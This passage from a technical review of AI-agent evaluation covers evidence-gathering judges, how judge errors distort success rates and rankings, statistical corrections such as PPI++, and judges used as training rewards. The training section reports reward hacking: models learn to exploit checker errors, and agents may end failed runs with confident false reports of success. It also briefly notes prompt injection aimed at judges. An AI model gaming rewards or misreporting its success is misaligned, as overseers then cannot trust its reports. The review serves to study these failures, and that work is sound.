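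For side effects and forbidden actions, logs kept by the services that an agent uses are more informative. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, collect three kinds of evidence on 300 tasks: the agent's trajectory, the services' own logs, and a copy of the final environment. The agent can't see the software that collects them. Code then compares the tool calls and logs with 125 rules about forbidden actions, and a language model grades only the criteria that code can't. The scores combine as follows:

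score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), where α + β = 1

Robustness is the share of tools the agent got working again after the testers made them fail. Any forbidden action sets the safety score to zero, which makes the whole score zero.

A plain language-model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that this system found, but only 13% of the robustness failures. The 44% is a share of the violations that Ye and colleagues had written rules for or otherwise detected, so it doesn't measure how many violations both methods missed. It does suggest that service logs are a better basis for safety verdicts than a judge's general impression of a run.

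### Creating the test situation

Sometimes the evidence is missing because the relevant situation never arose. A developer may want to know how a character in a life-simulation game responds to an insult, but in most sessions nobody insults it. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the judge into the game as a member of a simulated family. To test whether a character keeps its promises, the judge might ask it to fetch a coffee and then watch what it does. The judge returns "pass", "fail" or "insufficient", and can try again if the first attempt was inconclusive.

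Ryu and colleagues compared it with two judges that worked from recorded sessions, one of which could search the record. All three ran on GPT-5.4 mini and applied the same 32 criteria:

| Judge | Criteria decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the recording | 56% | 33% |
| Can search the recording | 54% | 40% |
| Takes part in the game | 92% | 70% |

An "insufficient" verdict counts as a disagreement, so a judge that decides only 54% of cases can agree with people on at most 54%. Among the cases they decided, the judge that took part and the judge that could search the recording both agreed with people roughly 75% of the time. Creating situations therefore let the judge decide more cases but didn't make its decisions much more accurate. The benefit was greatest for conflicts, where agreement rose from 17% to 96%.

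This method shows how an agent behaves when someone tests it, but it can't establish what the agent did in an earlier run with a real customer. Outside a game, it also needs a test environment, because provoking the agent could otherwise have real consequences.

### Uneven gains

The November 2026 edition of You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, compares five judges of this type with three models that were trained to reason about their verdicts but use no such procedure. The task was to choose the better of two written answers, so guessing gives about 50%. The table shows accuracy on three collections:

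| Collection | TIR-Judge | Four other Agent-as-a-Judge systems | Three reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0% to 87.6% | 80.1% to 86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2% to 66.9% | 70.4% to 73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8% to 51.9% | 64.6% to 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, which can run code while it judges, did well on all three collections. The other four did worse than the reasoning models on two of the collections, and one of those four was close to guessing on all three.

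These results suggest that tools or extra steps do not improve every judge. They are weaker evidence about judges of agents, because the collections contain finished answers and no environment to inspect. The systems also ran on different models. The definition of Agent-as-a-Judge used by You and colleagues includes systems in which several models divide up the criteria or discuss each other's reasons without gathering new evidence.

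The gains from tools vary on agent runs too. When Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three kinds of task, tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where F1 fell from 69.8% to 62.7%. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5-mini with tools did best at its medium reasoning setting, and DeepSeek did no better with extended reasoning.

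### Cost and interference

Gathering evidence takes more time and computation than reading a record once, and how much more depends on the source. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the single checking script. On *OSReward*, where it searched recordings, VeriCUA used about 350,000 tokens or more per run, around ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. A database query, by contrast, can show in one step what a judge might otherwise try to infer from dozens of screenshots. Evaluators can also save money by investigating only doubtful cases, as Liu and colleagues do in their audit of *OmniStepBench* scores.

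A judge with access to the environment can also change what it is supposed to measure. Opening an unread message may mark it as read, and testing a checkout may place another order. VeriCUA therefore chooses from a fixed list of commands that only read data, and software compares the relevant files before and after the checks. VeriCUA reads the clipboard last because doing so disturbs the screen. These restrictions make the judge safer but rule out some informative tests, such as submitting a form to see whether it works.

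Web pages and files can contain instructions aimed at the judge, an attack called prompt injection. You et al. list prompt injection and tool misuse among the main risks. Read-only access limits the damage a misled judge can do to the environment, but injected instructions can still change its verdict.

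## How judge errors change success rates, rankings and training

Every judge tested so far makes mistakes, even those that gather their own evidence. How much the mistakes matter depends on whether a developer uses the judge to measure one agent's success rate, to rank several agents or to train them. The effect on a success rate is easiest to calculate because it depends only on the judge's recall and false positive rate.

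### From the true rate to the reported rate

The runs that a judge passes are a mixture of true successes and false positives, so on average:

reported rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose a judge with a recall of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.15 grades two agents, which truly succeed on 40% and 50% of tasks:

- Weaker agent: 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 46.2%
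- Stronger agent: 0.50 × 0.93 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 54.0%

Both reported rates are too high, but their order is correct. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.8 because this judge's errors multiply any gap by its recall minus its false positive rate, or 0.93 − 0.15 = 0.78. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes failures as often as successes.

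Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low success rates and understate high ones. In this example, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 68%, and an agent that truly succeeds on 90% of tasks has a reported rate of 85%. A judge that overstates the success rates of today's agents may therefore understate those of better agents later, even if the judge hasn't changed.

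### When error rates differ between agents

The order was right because the judge had the same error rates for both agents. Suppose instead that its false positive rate is 0.30 for the weaker agent and 0.10 for the stronger one, perhaps because the weaker agent ends its failed runs with more convincing reports of success:

- Weaker agent: 0.40 × 0.93 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 55.2%
- Stronger agent: 0.50 × 0.93 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 51.5%

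The weaker agent now ranks higher, and testing both agents on more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The order reverses when the false positive rate for the weaker agent exceeds about 0.24.

Real judges show differences this large. In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, judges running on Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed 13.4% of the failed runs by the agent built on the same model and 31.7% of the other agents' failed runs. The Qwen agent had the lowest success rate of the four, so these false positives would have widened its gap to the others rather than reversed the order.

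A high false positive rate also inflates an agent's measured success rate less when the agent seldom fails. As a judge with the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini passed 37.5% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failed runs and 10.7% of the other agents'. But it overstated that agent's success rate by only 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 to 5.1 points for the others, because the agent had failed just 56 of its 259 runs.

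A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two agents in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can put a success rate up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. It could overrate the worse agent and underrate the better one, so 90% agreement guarantees the right order only if the agents are more than 20 points apart. For agents 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement. This is a worst case, since in practice some errors cancel out.

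They also describe how a judge could reverse an entire ranking. Suppose a judge's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and it grades several models that correctly answer every question it gets right and some that it gets wrong. Each of these additional correct answers contradicts the key, so the best model gets the lowest score. With real models, when Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the order changed considerably but did not reverse. A judge of agents is less exposed to this problem because it can compare its own view of the task with the record of the run.

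### Correcting a score

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the reversed-ranking example, the correction gives success rates of (0.552 − 0.30) / (0.93 − 0.30) = 40% for the weaker agent and (0.515 − 0.10) / (0.93 − 0.10) = 50% for the stronger one.

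To estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs human labels for runs by each agent. Sharing one set of labels across agents would take less labeling, but it can enlarge a false lead. If the evaluator assumed a false positive rate of 0.20 for both agents, the corrected success rates would be 48.2% and 43.2%. The weaker agent would still be ahead, and its lead would have grown from 3.7 points to about 5, because the correction divides every gap by J.

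Fiedler (2026) found a real case of this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam collection MMLU-Pro, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. A judge running on Mistral Large was poor at grading both, with a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
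|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting with shared error rates gave a less accurate estimate than no correction, and the resulting interval missed the true value by a wide margin. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

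On mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Evaluators therefore can't justify sharing labels just because a test finds no clear difference in the judge's error rates.

The judge in Fiedler's study graded exam answers rather than agent runs, and its J of 0.09 is unusually low. But some judges of web agents are not much better. The WebVoyager judge running on GPT-4o had a J of about 0.3 on Microsoft's two CUAVerifierBench sets.

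### How a correction widens the uncertainty

A corrected score is uncertain because the judge graded a limited number of runs and because people labelled a limited number. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + t² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R − F)²

Here p is the reported rate, t the true rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The judge graded n runs, and people labelled m₀ failures and m₁ successes. Grading more runs with the judge shrinks only the term containing n. Dividing by (R − F)², which is J squared, makes corrections for weak judges very imprecise.

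Suppose the judge with a recall of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.15 grades 1,000 runs by the agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks, and people label another 100 runs. The uncorrected success rate has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but it is centered on 46.2% instead of 40%. The corrected rate is centered on 40%, with a margin of 9.0 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of 9.6 points, so using the judge narrows the margin by only 0.6 points.

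Lee and colleagues calculated when such a correction is more precise than human labels alone. A judge that recognizes successes and failures equally well must be right at least 85% of the time on each, even if it grades unlimited runs. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

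### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. The judge grades many runs, and people label a small random sample that the judge also grades. The estimate is the judge's pass rate on the many runs plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the sample.

For example, a judge might pass 46% of 1,000 runs. In a separate sample of 100 runs, people pass 41 and the judge passes 47, so the judge overstates the success rate by about 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points from 46% gives a corrected success rate of about 40%. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate the judge's recall and false positive rate separately.

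A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the many runs − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge and gives the pass rate from the human labels alone. The method chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge does little harm. In the example with 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels, the best λ would reduce the margin of error to 6.6 points. Matching that without a judge would take about 215 human labels.

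In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, evaluators should make weaker claims rather than search for a better formula.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the kind of runs being measured. By contrast, Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the labelled set has a different share of successes from the runs being measured, as long as the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same on both. This is useful if an agent's success rate changes over time, but a new agent may also change the judge's error rates. In *iOSWorld*, for example, the judge disagreed with people twice as often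 on runs by two other agents as on those by the original agent.

Teams that send only doubtful runs to human reviewers don't have a random sample, so they can't use those labels directly in either calculation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. It develops a ranking method for cases where earlier results determine which models people compare next.

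### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much a judge can help even if it grades an unlimited number of runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated agent's success rate. Adding such a judge therefore helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. The result covers every unbiased method that uses pass-or-fail verdicts from random samples and treats the judge as a black box, without modeling which tasks it is more likely to misjudge.

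A grader that passes every run agrees with people exactly as often as the agent succeeds, so the theorem applies to any judge that does no better than this grader. By symmetry, the same limit holds for a judge that does no better than a grader that fails every run, as was the case for Pan and colleagues' judge on WebArena.

The next table shows the limit for the judge with a recall of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.15:

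| True success rate | Judge's agreement | Agreement of the better blind grader | Maximum value of one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 90% (fails every run) | 1.5 |
| 40% | 88% | 60% (fails every run) | 2.4 |
| 70% | 91% | 70% (passes every run) | 2.5 |
| 95% | 93% | 95% (passes every run) | 1.4 |

The judge saves the most human labels on agents of middling ability. It saves fewer as agents approach perfect scores, even though it agrees with people more often. High agreement can come with no savings. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and a judge passes a random 90% of its runs, the verdicts match the actual outcomes 82% of the time and the reported success rate is correct, but the verdicts contain no information about which runs succeeded.

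Dorner and colleagues interpret the theorem as a limit on using older models to evaluate newer ones. In their experiments with 2024 models and pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This limit may not hold fully for agents, because checking a task is often easier than doing it. A judge that can look up an order in a shop's database may nearly always grade a purchase correctly even if it couldn't have made the purchase itself, and the theorem would then not apply.

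### Advice on reporting

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough remedies for its errors, such as using several prompts. Lee and colleagues recommend publishing a corrected score with an interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the judged and the labelled runs.

Fiedler's more detailed checklist says evaluators should report whether a score is corrected and by what method, how many labels they used, and whether those labels came from each of the compared models. They should also report recall and the share of failures the judge correctly rejects, with confidence intervals, and how much J differs between the models. This is good advice for agent benchmarks too, although neither Fiedler nor Lee and colleagues tested it on agent runs. Most of the validation samples described earlier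 would not meet this standard, because they cover a single agent or have only overall agreement reported for them.

### A test with rankings of phone agents

Wang and colleagues tested how judge quality affects rankings by using the 931 labelled phone runs and 30 judges of MobileJudgeBench. They treated each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks as a separate entry, which gave 24 entries to rank. For each judge, they measured how closely its ranking matched the human one and how far its success rates were from the human rates. Then they checked which measures of judge quality went with better rankings:

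| Measure of judge quality | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.74 |
| Precision | 0.00 |

Precision did not predict ranking accuracy, apparently because several judges achieved high precision by marking many successful runs as failures. The five judges with over 90% precision had recall of only 62% to 79%.

The choice of judge moved some entries by up to 13 places. The size of these moves exaggerates the differences between judges, because seven of the 24 entries had true success rates between 49% and 54%, so a few changed verdicts could move an entry past several others. But the true rates ranged from 14% to 89% overall, which made the test easier than a real leaderboard. The ranking also mixes the ability of the agents with the difficulty of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues measured judge quality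 and ranking accuracy on the same runs, so some of the correlation between the two is built in.

Two of the judges show both what the error formula explains and what it leaves out. J is calculated here from the published recall and balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | J | Match with human ranking | Average error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73% | 98% | 0.58 | 0.92 | 17 points |
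| AndroidArena method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 15 points |

The formula predicts the errors in the success rates well. Across all runs, 53% of which succeeded, it gives reported rates of about 71% for the lenient Qwen judge and 39% for the strict Claude judge. But it doesn't predict the difference in their rankings. If each judge's error rates were constant, both would reproduce the human order apart from chance errors, which should affect them similarly because their values of J are almost the same. The Claude judge's error rates probably varied more between entries. A lenient judge can therefore inflate success rates badly and still rank agents fairly well.

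### Judges as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If a judge supplies the rewards, its false positives reinforce failed attempts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed this for a common training method, GRPO. Let p be the share of bad attempts, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards:

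rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Training makes bad attempts rarer if J is positive, doesn't improve the model if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is negative. In theory, any judge with a positive J eventually leads to the same result as a perfect judge, but more slowly. Experiments with a small model on programming tasks confirmed that training switches from improving the model to making it worse at J = 0.

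*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that random errors did little harm to training. When the rates of both kinds of error rose from 5% to 30%, the best average reward fell only from 0.892 to 0.869, although each figure comes from a single random seed.

Errors that a model can learn to cause are much more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% for a model trained with correct rewards. In another, a language-model judge tended to accept answers with a typical opening phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". An agent could similarly learn to end every run with a confident report of success. A judge's error rates may also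 change as the agent improves, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-7B, on easy tasks from AndroidWorld. They used four sources of reward: the benchmark's own code and the simple-prompt judge running on three different models. Then they tested each trained agent with the benchmark's code. J is again calculated from their published figures, and "best" means the highest score at any point in training:

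| Source of reward | Accuracy | J | Best on easy tasks | Best on all tasks | All tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's code | 94.6% | 0.86 | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 0.85 | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 0.72 | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 0.79 | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate verdicts did better, but J predicted the results less well than accuracy did. The benchmark's code and GPT-5-mini had almost the same J, yet the agents trained on their verdicts finished 9 points apart on easy tasks. One likely reason is that the code also graded the final test, which gave it an advantage over any judge. Qwen had a higher J than GPT-5.2 but did not produce a better agent.

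Wang and colleagues suggest that false positives do more harm in training than false negatives, since GPT-5.2 produced fewer of them than Qwen and the phone agent trained on its rewards led at the best point in training. Gupta and Joshi report weak support for this from experiments by Rad and colleagues. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. But the phone agents trained on GPT-5.2 and Qwen tied at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues appear, from the computing time they report, to have done only one training run for each source of reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* cautions that its comparisons don't show that either precision or recall is generally preferable.

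Developers may need to set up a judge differently if agents learn to exploit its errors. With GPT-5-mini, a vote among the six judging methods had 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall when three votes were enough to pass a run, and 95.1% precision and 67.4% recall when five were required. Requiring three votes gives the higher J and is the better choice under the theory for random errors, but requiring five would be safer if agents learn to exploit false positives.

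Gupta and Joshi write that no studies have yet trained agents to measure the effect of such errors. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is an exception, but it used only one small agent, one phone benchmark and one judging prompt. Their ranking results come from the same study, so neither the training result nor the ranking results yet have independent support from web, desktop or customer-service agents.
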